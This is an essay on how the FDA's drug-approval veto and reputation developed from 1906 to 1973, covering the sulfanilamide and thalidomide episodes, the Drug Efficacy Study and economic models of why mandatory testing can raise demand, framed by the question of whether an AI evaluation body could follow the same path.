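# How FDA approval became valuable and gained defenders, and whether an AI evaluation body could follow

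## What the FDA's approval power is and what its reputation means

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the US federal agency that decides which medicines companies may sell to Americans. Under the U.S. Code (2020), nobody may send a new drug across state lines without an approved application, which must include full reports of the studies of whether the drug is safe and effective. This is an example of approval regulation, in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to allow or refuse its sale.

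The FDA can keep a drug off the market. Very few government bodies have this kind of power, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2007) observes in a draft introduction to *Reputation and Power*, his history of the agency. Most regulators step in later, by fining a factory that pollutes or seizing goods already in the shops. Carpenter adds that this veto gives the FDA far more influence than its modest resources would suggest. Because the United States is the most profitable drug market in the world, companies everywhere plan around the agency's decisions.

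People who want governments to test artificial intelligence (AI) have taken an interest in this history. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, wants an FDA-style approval process for AI (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026). *Certified Safe* (2024) makes the case for seriously considering approval regulation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), the industry and the US administration could soon agree on a different design, a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Any such body, like the government's existing evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have to survive changes of administration and the displeasure of rich companies.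 The FDA has done so, keeping its veto since 1938 even though drug companies and the main doctors' association fought many of its powers. Some of its old opponents later defended it. Kathleen Boozang, reviewing Carpenter's book for the law journal Jotwell in 2012, doubted that the United States could produce such an agency again.

### How a drug reaches the market

The FDA's *Drug Approval* is a teaching case that describes the approval process as it stood in 2015. It follows a fictional diabetes pill, lowagliflozin, made by a small company with no experience with the agency.

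The company first tests the compound in animals. It looks for toxic effects in two species, studies how the body absorbs and excretes the compound, and checks how the compound affects the heart, lungs, liver, kidneys and nervous system. Discovery and animal testing take three to six years in total, and most compounds don't get past this stage.

To test the pill in people, the company needs an exemption from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs between states. It asks for one in an Investigational New Drug application, which contains the animal results, the manufacturing details and the plan for the first human trial. It then waits 30 days, during which FDA staff can put the trial on hold if they think it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. If the company hears nothing in that time, it may begin once an institutional review board, a separate panel of scientists and laypeople, has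 also approved the trial and the consent form that volunteers sign.

Human trials come in three phases and take six or seven years. The FDA's *Drug Approval Process*, a chart for the public, gives typical numbers. Phase 1 involves 20 to 80 healthy volunteers and mainly looks for side effects. In Phase 2, the company gives the drug to hundreds of patients, often comparing them with others on a placebo, to get a first idea of whether it works. Phase 3 involves thousands of patients. Before it begins, the company and the agency meet to settle the dose, the kind of patient and the primary endpoint, the single outcome that determines whether the trial succeeds.

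The agency generally wanted at least two well-controlled trials to support an application, because one good result can be a fluke. If a useless drug had a 1-in-40 chance of looking effective in one trial, it would have a 1-in-1,600 chance of looking effective in both of two independent trials.

After the trials, the company files a New Drug Application containing all its animal and human data. In 2022 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $3.1 million, though a small firm could get the fee waived on its first application. Within 60 days the FDA decides whether the file is complete enough to review. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists then examine the data, which takes ten months in a standard review and six in a priority one. Inspectors visit factories and some of the clinics that ran the trials to compare the records with what the company submitted.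 The FDA and the company also negotiate the label line by line, including the uses for which the company may sell the drug. The agency approves a drug only for stated uses, so it always judges whether the drug is safe and effective as a particular treatment for particular patients.

The company then receives either an approval letter or a "complete response" letter, which lists what is wrong and what would fix it. The problem may be a small manufacturing fault, or it may require another trial, which a small company may not be able to afford. After approval, the company must keep reporting harms, and the FDA can demand further studies, add warnings, restrict the drug's use or, rarely, take it off the market.

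Throughout, the company pays for the trials and runs them, while the agency's staff set the standard of proof and check the work. Congress and the FDA built this system in stages:

- 1906: Congress passes the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which lets federal chemists act against adulterated or mislabelled medicines already on sale.
- 1938: After a poisonous medicine kills more than 100 people, Congress gives the FDA power to review the safety of new drugs before sale.
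- 1962: After the sedative thalidomide causes birth defects abroad, Congress adds efficacy, meaning whether a drug does what its maker says it does, and gives the agency authority over clinical research.
- 1992: Congress introduces user fees, which companies pay to fund the review of their products. The FDA accepts review deadlines in return.
- Today: The veto stands, but the agency is in trouble. A former employee writing in the magazine Asterisk put its losses from staff cuts at about 15%, and Perrone (2026), in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, described alarm among staff at much faster reviews for drugs that the Trump administration favours.

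### Reputation and its audiences

Carpenter's 2010 book argues that reputation explains why the FDA became so much stronger than other agencies with clear legal mandates. The statutes don't explain the difference. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as "a set of beliefs about an organization's capacities, intentions, history, and mission", held by a network of audiences.

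An audience here is a group whose opinion of the agency affects its power. Congress can expand the FDA's authority or cut its budget, judges can uphold or overturn its decisions, scientists can vouch for its methods, and patients can protest at its offices. These groups want different things and see different sides of the agency. In *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that an agency can show a good-cop face, a bad-cop face and a helpful face to different people. The public mostly saw the FDA as a protector, while drug companies saw it as a policeman.

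Carpenter also divides reputation into four parts, based on what the beliefs are about. Henry Miller, a former FDA official and a critic of the book, describes them in *Drug Kingpin*, his 2010 review for Issues in Science and Technology. Performance reputation concerns whether the agency gets its decisions right. Technical reputation concerns its expertise and methods. Procedural reputation concerns whether it follows the accepted rules of law and science. Moral reputation concerns its compassion for the people its decisions affect and its independence from those who want to influence it.

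An agency can have a good reputation in one respect and a bad one in another. Suppose the FDA approved lowagliflozin after a careful review and the pill later turned out to cause strokes. The agency's performance would look poor, though nobody could fault its procedure. Or suppose it approved the pill early, on thin evidence, because patients had pleaded for it. Patients might call that decision humane while statisticians called it incompetent. An official who wants to protect the agency's reputation therefore has to decide which part of it to protect, and with which audience.

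Carpenter argues that an agency's reputation and power strengthen each other. Members of Congress are more willing to give authority to an agency they think competent, and companies obey more promptly when they expect it to be strict. Power also builds reputation, because the authority to refuse drugs gives officials a chance to be proved right in public. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who refused to approve thalidomide for the American market, could become a heroine only because the agency already had that authority.

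### Three kinds of power

"Power" in this theory covers more than the veto. Carpenter separates three kinds.

Directive power is the ability to order a company to do something, such as admit inspectors or recall a product. In 2008, for example, the FDA told makers of diabetes drugs to show that their drugs did not unacceptably raise the risk of heart disease, which is already higher in people with diabetes. Its guidance called for an independent committee to judge every heart problem in the Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials without seeing information that might bias it.

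The FDA's gatekeeping power comes from its veto, but much of that power works without a refusal. A company may drop a promising compound in Phase 2 because its managers expect the FDA to turn it down. The agency has then shaped which medicines exist without making a decision that a newspaper could report. Investors also anticipate the agency's decisions. Keith Whittington describes an example in *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review for Reason. In the spring of 1987, the biotechnology firm Genentech lost a quarter of its stock-market value overnight after a hint that an FDA panel, which could only advise the agency, had doubts about the firm's first big drug.

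The same power reaches people whom the FDA does not license. The agency can't revoke a doctor's license or forbid a university to do research. But companies need trial data that the agency will accept, so they stop funding researchers who break its rules. *Gatekeeping and the FDA's Role in Human Subjects Protection* (Carpenter, 2004) shows how seldom the agency had to use its heaviest sanctions. It had never disqualified an institutional review board, yet over two decades research institutions had disbanded theirs more than 60 times after FDA findings of serious violations. Between 1978 and 1994 it disqualified only 19 clinical investigators, while more than 110 accepted lesser sanctions or signed consent agreements. These counts are better evidence that researchers and institutions feared the FDA than that volunteers were safe, and Carpenter leaves open whether the system protects volunteers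 as well as it could.

Conceptual power, the third kind, is the power to set the terms and standards of evidence that an industry and its scientists use. The three-phase sequence of trials is one result of this power. For lowagliflozin, the accepted primary endpoint is the change in HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over about three months. A scientifically sound trial with a different primary endpoint might still fail to win approval. According to the account in Asterisk, in 1982 Genentech ran a study without asking whether the FDA would accept its endpoints, and the agency rejected the product.

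Little of this is in the legislation. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute complains that the 1962 amendment never required new randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, and that the FDA added the requirement for new trials through regulation. The article calls this a power grab, while Carpenter's admirers see an agency turning good academic practice into an industry-wide rule. Both camps agree that officials decided what would count as proof, working from a short phrase in the statute.

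The three kinds are hard to separate in practice. A diabetes company obeys the 2008 order and measures HbA1c largely because it wants its drug approved. Still, the FDA's ideas have spread to countries where it has no veto. Regulators in dozens of countries have modelled themselves on it, and when China began reforming its drug reviews in 2015, it brought its rules closer to those of the FDA and other foreign authorities. Some of this is because companies want to sell in America and would rather run one set of trials than two, but much of it seems to come from respect for the FDA's method.

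### Capture and other explanations

Many economists and political scientists would instead begin with capture theory, whose pioneers include the political scientist Marver Bernstein and the economist George Stigler. In Whittington's outline in Reason, its proponents argue that regulation often ends up benefiting the regulated firms most, and that large firms use it against small ones. Drug approval could serve that purpose, because a giant company can pay for trials on thousands of patients, while the maker of lowagliflozin may run out of money.

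Carpenter's main objection is that the drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of the powers the FDA acquired, which would be surprising if those powers were meant to serve them. He is equally unpersuaded by the opposite view, that the agency simply overreaches and obstructs, because it has been flexible about many drugs, including treatments for HIV and cancer.

The first objection works well against the idea that drug companies designed the system, but less well against the claim that regulation ends up serving them. A firm can fight a rule, lose, pay to comply, and then benefit because the rule keeps out competitors who haven't paid. Carpenter himself limits the period in which companies were plainly intimidated by the FDA to roughly the 1930s through the early 1990s, and he told Pharmaceutical Executive that user fees had since added to the impression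 that the industry controls the agency.

Miller, who spent a decade and a half at the agency, offers a third explanation. In Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that officials often serve their own interests by seeking bigger budgets and wider duties and by avoiding blame. Approving a harmful drug can end an official's career, while delaying a good drug usually goes unnoticed. This is closer to Carpenter's view than Miller allows, since officials experience damage to the agency's reputation as blame. But the two differ over motive. Carpenter thinks officials usually seek authority when they believe they can use it for public health, while Miller thinks they seek it whether or not they believe this. The agency became more flexible once AIDS and cancer patients began to protest, but that doesn't settle the argument, because officials would have moved faster whether they cared about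 patients or only wanted the protests to stop.

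## How the FDA earned its standing with Congress, doctors and scientists, 1906 to 1973

The FDA did not approve medicines during its first three decades. In 1906 Congress gave the job of policing them to the Bureau of Chemistry, an office in the Department of Agriculture that took the name Food and Drug Administration in 1930. Its chemists could act against a medicine if the label misstated the ingredients or made a demonstrably false claim. Harvey Wiley, the chemist often called the father of the 1906 law, thought this would be enough. He expected makers to correct violations once the chemists had found and explained them, according to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th Anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. But a company could still sell a useless or dangerous medicine as long as its label was accurate.

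### The doctors' seal of approval

Doctors could turn to the American Medical Association (AMA) to learn which medicines to trust. In 1905 its trustees set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to judge the branded medicines that companies sold to the profession. Simmons (1905), who edited the association's journal, announced fifteen members, including Wiley, in *Letter from Chicago*. He explained that the council was technically only a committee to advise him on advertisements, but in practice it would examine products whether or not anyone wanted to advertise them.

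Puckner, the council's secretary, set out its rules in *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future* (1919). A company had to disclose what was in its product and in what amounts, and supply a method for checking this. It could not advertise most products to the public, exaggerate what they did, or choose a name that hinted at the disease they treated. The council also refused products it considered worthless, and mixtures whose makers could not justify combining the ingredients. It told the company of any objections first, so the company could change a name or drop a claim and try again. Accepted products went into an annual book, *New and Nonofficial Remedies*, usually for three years, after which the council examined them again.

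The council's verdicts had no legal force. The AMA enforced them by refusing to advertise products that fell short, and its journal was an influential place to advertise. Morris Fishbein succeeded Simmons as editor. In the 1930s, while Congress was considering a new drug law, he stressed in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection* that manufacturers paid nothing for examinations, because the association's publications covered the cost.

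The sanction had little reach beyond the AMA's own pages. When the association asked other medical journals to refuse advertisements for unapproved remedies, *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908), a reply from the independent medical press, called the request unreasonable and predicted that many would ignore it. Puckner admitted that companies could also out-advertise the council, which published its objections to a product once while the maker's advertisements appeared repeatedly. Some respectable firms followed the rules for most of their products and ignored them for a few profitable ones.

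The AMA eventually abandoned the seal. Whittington, writing in Reason, links this to the FDA's rise after 1938, when the association stopped being the leading source of information on drug safety. Money may have mattered too. Drug advertising paid for a growing share of the AMA's operating expenses after 1924, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*. The examination was free, but companies paid for the advertisements that followed approval, so each refusal cost the AMA income. That gave it a motive to drop the seal, though losing its readers to a government agency with a veto would have been reason enough.

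### Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

After Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, FDA officials asked for a stronger law. According to the FDA's *Part II*, a page of the agency's history, they wanted power over false therapeutic claims, cosmetics, medical devices and advertising, and a clear right to inspect factories. They put together an exhibit of harmful products that were legal under the 1906 Act, and a reporter nicknamed it "The American Chamber of Horrors". Women's groups supported the bill, while makers of patent medicines, the secret-formula remedies sold directly to the public, lobbied against it. The Senate held hearings in 1933, 1934 and 1935, but the bill remained in Congress for five years.

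In the summer of 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for bacterial infections. Massengill's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The law did not require toxicity tests, and the company checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and smell before sending out 633 shipments of it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide" (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The elixir destroyed patients' kidneys and killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

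The AMA, not the FDA, discovered the poison. Its laboratory identified the diethylene glycol after doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths, and the association warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard about the deaths from a New York doctor three days after the AMA did. By then Massengill had sent telegrams asking for the product back without saying it was lethal. FDA officials insisted on a second, blunter message, then sent nearly all of their 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles.

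The inspectors went through thousands of order slips and tracked down the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas authorities jailed him. A woman in East St. Louis said she had destroyed her bottle, but when an inspector asked how, she said she had thrown it out of the window, and he found it unbroken in the alley. With help from state and local officials, the agency recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. At the same number of deaths per gallon, the recovered drug could have killed around 4,000 more people.

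The inspectors could seize the medicine only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, and it contained none, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no case. Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner, publicized this. He called the misbranding charge "technical and trivial", listed other drugs that were killing or blinding Americans, including dinitrophenol, and told the public that such harm would continue until Congress required medicines to be safe.

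The agency also got more than its share of the credit. Officials took reporters along as they flew around the country seizing bottles. ACSH, an advocacy group, complains that the government did not credit the AMA, the Tulsa doctors, local health departments or even the telegraph company. At first, though, the press gave the story little space. Whittington says early reports treated it as a story about black southerners taking a remedy for venereal disease. The essay in Asterisk says most victims were African-American men, but Whittington calls that picture inaccurate, and the number of children who died supports him. Both accounts say the coverage changed because the Department of Agriculture publicised the death of a white girl and Henry Wallace, its secretary, handed out photographs of her.

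On 25 June 1938, Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gave the FDA its veto. *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes the FDA as changing from a policing agency that mostly confiscated adulterated drugs into one that increasingly oversaw how companies evaluated new drugs.

### Judging efficacy before the law required it

The 1938 Act required the FDA to judge whether a drug was safe. That is easy for a poison such as antifreeze, but most useful drugs also do some harm. Liver damage might be acceptable in a drug for a fatal infection but not in one for a headache. Reviewers therefore began to ask whether a drug's benefits outweighed its harms at a given dose and over a given course of treatment. This required them to ask whether the drug had any benefits, which led naturally to comparing it with a placebo or an existing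 drug.

According to Whittington, the officials worked this out with a favoured group of university professors and company researchers, who preferred large controlled studies to doctors' testimonials. In the 1950s the agency went further and demanded to see package inserts and marketing brochures before companies sent them to doctors. Opponents argued that the FDA was exceeding its mandate and that doctors should decide with each patient whether a drug worked.

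In the 1950s the FDA still had little money and weak science. An outside committee that evaluated it in 1955 criticised the science and called for three or four times the budget, according to the historian Dominique Tobbell's *Allied Against Reform*. In 1959 Louis Lasagna, a clinical pharmacologist at Johns Hopkins University, suggested to the drug companies' trade association that industry and universities jointly advise the government, to strengthen the FDA and keep it from interfering unwisely in drug development. The association liked the idea but did nothing, because its members did not yet find the agency very threatening. This account differs from Carpenter's history, which describes an intimidating regulator, and suggests that the FDA's scientific reputation was still modest just before its greatest success.

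### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

That success began as a dispute about prices. In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened an investigation into what drug companies charged, and in April 1961 he introduced a bill. The FDA had helped to draft reform legislation, and university experts, including Lasagna, spoke in favor of it. Lasagna briefed Kefauver's team on how to test drugs for safety and efficacy and, according to David Healy's blog, testified at short notice after another expert dropped out because of a suspect political background.

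The AMA opposed the efficacy requirement. Hugh Hussey, who chaired its board, told Congress that only a patient's own physician had the knowledge to decide whether a drug worked for that patient. Its president, Leonard Larson, went further, telling drug executives that doctors and the industry were "involved in a large scale war" against government control of health care. He counted both public insurance for the elderly and the FDA's evaluation of drugs as parts of the same campaign. The AMA still accepted expert review of medicines if the experts worked for the profession, but its position had changed greatly since 1905, when it ran its own efficacy reviews and had the government's chief food and drug chemist on the panel.

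By the summer of 1962 Kefauver's bill was, in Tobbell's words, "all but dead". Meanwhile, thousands of babies in Europe had been born with severely shortened limbs after their mothers took thalidomide during pregnancy. At the FDA, Frances Kelsey had refused to approve the drug because she was not satisfied that it was safe. Few Americans knew this until July, when Morton Mintz of The Washington Post reported it under the headline "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off of Market".

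Staff of Kefauver's subcommittee had timed the story to revive the bill, leaking it to Mintz, who confirmed the details with the FDA. Kelsey had indeed kept the drug out, and the leak made her decision public when the FDA's allies in Congress most needed it. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed the amendments in October.

The new law didn't follow very directly from the disaster. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the FDA had already used its 1938 safety powers to keep it off the US market. Yet the law's best-known provision required proof that a drug worked. The law also required firms to satisfy the FDA about their testing plans before trying a new drug on people, which was closer to the worry thalidomide had raised. Kefauver's proposals on prices mostly failed. Congress refused, for example, to make doctors prescribe cheaper generic versions, and the companies' profits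 stayed high.

Manufacturers now had to show efficacy with "substantial evidence", which Congress defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by experts trained to evaluate the drug. A doctor's experience with his own patients did not meet that definition. Congress had therefore taken a side in an argument among doctors about whether such experience could show that a drug worked, and that argument largely determined who would support the FDA over the next decade.

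### Pharmacologists as allies

University researchers and practising doctors had been arguing for years about who could judge a drug. William Coon, a professor of surgery at the University of Michigan, thought the ordinary practitioner lacked the inclination and the research background to do so objectively. Sidney Merlis, who directed psychiatric research at a state hospital in New York, took the practitioners' side, replying that academics' prestige gave their opinions more weight than their practical experience deserved. In 1964 Daniel Shaw, a physician at the drug firm Wyeth, told colleagues that a small set of "academic prigs" were their most severe critics and advised them to get to know these people.

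Academics did not all support the FDA, however. In 1963 a committee of medical colleges collected 650 replies from 75 medical schools and found little enthusiasm for the new rules. Researchers disliked the paperwork and expected to do fewer drug trials. Tobbell argues that the drug industry used such grievances to build an alliance with academic physicians, and that this alliance restrained the agency.

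This alliance worked through the Drug Research Board. In 1962 the drug companies' trade association paid for a commission of academic and industry scientists to study drug safety. The commission recommended a permanent body of experts, which its chairman compared to a supreme court, and the National Academy of Sciences agreed to house the board. Many of the board's academic members also had ties to drug companies. They argued that anybody who knew enough about drugs to be useful would have such ties, and the FDA accepted this.

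The 1962 amendments applied the efficacy standard to drugs already on the market, but by 1966 the FDA had barely begun to review them. James Goddard, its new commissioner, lacked the staff for the review, so he asked the board to organise it. The National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013) describes thirty panels with 180 specialists in all. The panels read briefs from each manufacturer, asked for further evidence, searched the FDA's files and added published studies they knew of. They then judged each claim for each drug separately.

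Sources measure the size of the task differently. The U.S. Supreme Court later noted that the FDA had let more than 9,000 applications take effect between 1938 and 1962, and that about 4,000 of the drugs were still on sale. The academy says the panels reviewed 3,000 to 4,000 drugs, while the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* puts the number at more than 3,400. Because many drugs carried several claims, the academy says, the panels made tens of thousands of separate decisions. Two panels shared the roughly 300 heart and circulation products, according to *Cardiovascular Drugs*, an editorial on their work.

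The panels took about three years. The FDA then acted on their findings and, by Tobbell's count, took some 300 drugs off the market. Acting on the rest has taken far longer. The agency issued a final decision on one group of hormone combinations in May 2026, and a few cases, including one on amphetamines, are still open. The drugs in those cases may stay on sale until the FDA decides.

The arrangement gave the FDA the judgement of 180 specialists it could not have hired, and made the verdicts harder to dismiss as the work of bureaucrats. But the academy had refused in advance to shield the agency's decisions on particular drugs, and its experts had views of their own. When Senator Gaylord Nelson again proposed making doctors prescribe generics, the leaders of the efficacy study argued that nobody had shown that generic copies worked as well in patients. Brand-name drug companies were delighted,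 and Nelson's bills died in committee. Lasagna, who had helped Kefauver, also opposed generic prescribing.

Tobbell argues persuasively that the alliance between industry and academics beat the reformers on generics and prices. Her evidence is weaker that the alliance restrained the FDA on efficacy, since the same board organised a review that led to companies losing hundreds of products. The pharmacologists sided with the FDA on what counted as proof but had no general loyalty to the agency.

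### The courts back the agency

One drug the panels condemned was Panalba, a popular Upjohn capsule that combined the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin. Upjohn had sold it with the FDA's approval since 1957. Mintz (1969), the reporter who had made Kelsey famous, wrote in Science that the FDA commissioner, Herbert Ley, had predicted a long legal fight.

In July 1969 Upjohn won a federal court order in Michigan that stopped the FDA from removing Panalba and related Upjohn drugs until Ley had dealt with the company's objections. Ley considered and rejected them, and in September he ordered the drugs off the market without the full evidentiary hearing Upjohn wanted. On the same day he published rules on what an adequate and well-controlled study had to include. Upjohn took the case to a federal appeals court, and its trade association filed a brief in support.

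Upjohn defended its Panalba products by saying that 23,000 American physicians regularly prescribed them and that patients had taken more than 750 million doses. Its scientific case consisted of 54 documents, many of them testimonials. The FDA relied on the unanimous conclusion of thirty specialists that the products were ineffective as combinations, and on the panels' finding that novobiocin often caused rashes and liver trouble. The Sixth Circuit sided with the FDA in *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970). The judges reasoned that popularity among doctors was no substitute for controlled studies, because medical history was "littered with once favored but now discarded remedies".

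The AMA's council had said much the same fifty years earlier, when it refused mixtures whose makers offered only testimonials. But it could not stop a company from selling 750 million doses anyway. The FDA could stop such sales, and after the ruling it could also refuse a hearing to a company that had no proper studies.

In 1973 the Supreme Court went further, holding that the FDA could decide for itself, subject to review by judges, which products counted as "new drugs" and so needed approval. The Court based this on the agency's "specialized competence and expertise". An outside committee had found that expertise inadequate in 1955. The FDA had improved since then, but much of the competence it showed in these cases came from the academy's panels.

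### Did disasters make the agency?

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes the usual scholarly explanation for new regulation, in which a disaster shows the public what an unregulated market can do and politicians respond to the outcry. Tobbell finds this pattern in 1906, 1938 and 1962. Carpenter argues instead that the main cause was the FDA and its allies in Congress, who had wanted new powers for years and shaped how the public understood each crisis.

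Campbell's list of dangerous drugs suggests that harm alone was not enough to move Congress. Dinitrophenol had been killing and blinding people for years before 1937, and Congress did not act. A crisis apparently leads to legislation only when somebody explains what it means and has a remedy ready. But preparation alone didn't work either. FDA officials promoted one bill for five years, and Kefauver spent more than a year on another. The first was stuck until people had died, and the second until babies had been harmed.

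The content of the two laws helps separate the effects of preparation and disaster. The 1962 efficacy requirement came from a bill that Kefauver had introduced more than a year before the thalidomide story broke, so preparation explains it better. The origin of the 1938 veto over new drugs is less clear. Ballentine writes that Congress added the section on new drugs to prevent another Massengill, and the FDA's own history does not include pre-market approval among the main demands it lists for the early 1930s. But according to the Asterisk account, which follows Carpenter, the agency had been seeking approval power for some time. If Ballentine is right, the FDA gained its most important power because of the disaster, and the agency's skill was in being ready to ask for it.

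Carpenter's critics would add that the officials' skill does not show they were acting in the public interest. Whittington describes officials who exploited each scandal to extend their reach. Kelsey's story also fits Miller's point about blame in Issues in Science and Technology. She became a national heroine for refusing a drug, and no reviewer could expect similar recognition for promptly approving a good one. Economists later blamed this kind of caution for the "drug lag", the delay before new European drugs reached American patients. The Kelsey episode helped the agency win its standing, but it could also have taught its staff to refuse too many drugs.

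By October 1962 the FDA's allies had a bill already written, which mattered because Congress had only a few months of public attention. They also had an act of competence that anyone could understand. In 1937 that had been the recall of a medicine that had already killed people. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide was more impressive because it came before the drug reached the American market. The benefit of a refusal is usually hard to see, because nobody can identify the patients a rejected drug would have injured. But European regulators had let thalidomide through, and the birth defects in Europe showed Americans what Kelsey had prevented.

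The FDA's expert allies mattered most after the law passed. Without the academy's panels, Goddard would have had too few scientists to judge several thousand old drugs, and Ley would have faced Upjohn's 23,000 doctors with only his own staff's opinion.

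## Why mandatory testing can raise demand for a product

Upjohn fought the FDA over Panalba because proving that a drug works is expensive and the attempt may fail. But economists have found reasons why compulsory testing can help the companies that pay for it. Customers who trust the test may buy more, or pay more, than those who have only the maker's word.

### The market for lemons

The usual starting point is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), whose main example is used cars. Owners know whether their car is bad (a "lemon"), but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on offer then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars decide not to sell either.

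Akerlof shows that this can destroy a market. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should sell. But at a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. Buyers value such a car at 0.75 and won't pay 1. At any other price, too, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than its price, so nobody trades.

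The owner of a good car in this market would pay for an inspection that buyers trusted. *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (Katz 2007) applies this idea to medicines. In 1891 a London company promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its Carbolic Smoke Ball, which gave off poisonous fumes and prevented nothing. With so many products like this on sale, a company with a useful remedy had trouble standing out. Katz argues that the FDA's review now certifies quality, which makes new drugs more valuable and may encourage companies to develop them. He complains that most cost-benefit studies of drug regulation ignore this effect, though he doesn't measure it himself.

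Akerlof's result depends on sellers knowing more than buyers. If both sides are equally unsure about each car, they can still trade at a price based on its expected quality. Makers of new drugs often don't know whether the drugs work either, so the case for testing those drugs has to rest on what people gain when everyone learns more.

### A model of confidence

In their 2009 working paper *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, published in a journal the next year, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff offer an explanation of why mandatory testing can raise demand for a product. They were responding to proposals, made around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, for a safety commission that would vet mortgages and credit cards, and they wanted to know what such a regulator does besides keeping out dangerous products.

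In the model, a company has a product of quality x, a number between 0 and 1 that nobody knows exactly. For a drug, x could be the share of patients it helps. Beliefs about x follow a Beta distribution, as if people had seen n earlier trials, of which θ succeeded. The expected quality is then θ/n, and the variance, which measures how uncertain people are, is θ(n−θ)/(n²(n+1)). The company knows θ, which can take one of two values. The regulator knows n but has only a rough idea of which value θ takes.

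The company can run up to two tests, paying for each. A test succeeds with probability x, the product's quality, and everyone sees the result. The company can also withdraw the product or pay to submit it for approval. If the regulator approves it, the company earns x and the regulator earns x − k. If not, both earn nothing. The regulator therefore wants to approve only products whose expected quality is above k, a threshold that might reflect public fear of a disaster.

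Suppose n is 10, k is 0.41, and θ is 4 for a stronger product and 3 for a weaker one. The table gives the expected quality after different test results, with the variance in brackets.

| Test results | Stronger product | Weaker product |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.400 (0.0218) | 0.300 (0.0191) |
| One success | 0.455 (0.0207) | 0.364 (0.0193) |
| One success, one failure | 0.417 (0.0187) | 0.333 (0.0171) |
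| Two successes | 0.500 (0.0192) | 0.417 (0.0187) |

Without a regulator, the company would start selling immediately, because a test costs money and on average doesn't change the product's expected quality. The stronger product has a 40% chance of rising to 5/11 and a 60% chance of falling to 4/11, which averages 0.40. With a regulator, an untested product earns nothing, because 0.40 and 0.30 are both below the bar, so the company tests. One success lifts the stronger product above the bar, to 5/11. The weaker one needs two successes to reach 5/12, and has only an 11% chance of getting them.

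The regulator has a harder job than the table suggests because it sees the test results but not θ. If it thinks the two kinds of product are equally common, it expects a product with one success to have a quality of about 0.416, so it approves. This lets through some weaker products, whose expected quality is only 0.364. If it thinks three-quarters of products are weak, it expects a product with one success to have a quality of about 0.39. It then refuses some or all of these products, depending on the costs, and more companies run a second test. The regulator can approve weaker products and refuse stronger ones, but companies still test more than they would if they could sell without permission.

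Those tests reduce uncertainty: on average, the first lowers the variance by an eleventh, and two together lower it by a sixth. A surprising result can briefly raise the variance. For example, when the weaker product succeeds once, its variance goes from 0.0191 to 0.0193. The company and the regulator disagree only about how good a product has to be, and although neither cares about information for its own sake, their disagreement leaves everyone better informed.

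In the model, buyers use one product at a time and learn how good it is from experience. They are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about average quality and don't mind gambling. Uncertainty still affects their choices, because a product they have dropped is worth less to them if they return to it. They therefore stay too long with a mediocre product when they are unsure about the alternatives. Testing makes them surer, so they switch sooner to better products, and also to cheaper ones of the same quality. They may even choose a tested product over an untested one that looks slightly better.

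The result for risk-neutral buyers depends heavily on this switching cost. If switching were free, uncertainty could make a product more attractive, since a buyer could try it and drop it if it disappointed. The argument is simpler and more robust for buyers who dislike risk, as many patients and doctors presumably do, because they value lower uncertainty in itself.

### What the model assumes

For mandatory testing to raise demand, the results have to be visible to buyers, unbiased and impossible for the company to predict. If a company could hide its failures, buyers would learn little from a success. A biased test would make buyers confident in a wrong estimate of the product's quality. And if a company knew the results beforehand, it could run only the tests it would pass. Randomised drug trials can come close to meeting these conditions, though tests of AI models may not.

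Carpenter and colleagues also assume that buyers get the results for free and believe them. They acknowledge that even published trials often don't affect which medicine a patient gets, and that the benefit shrinks if people think the regulator is careless or colluding with companies. Their model leaves out fraud, sudden disasters, buyers' misjudgements and many of the costs of running an approval system, so it can't show that such a system is worth having.

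The result also depends heavily on a less obvious assumption, that the company earns x from any product on the market, tested or not. Buyers therefore never reward voluntary testing, and the company tests only when required to. In a real market, a company might run trials to win customers, and the regulator would then add less.

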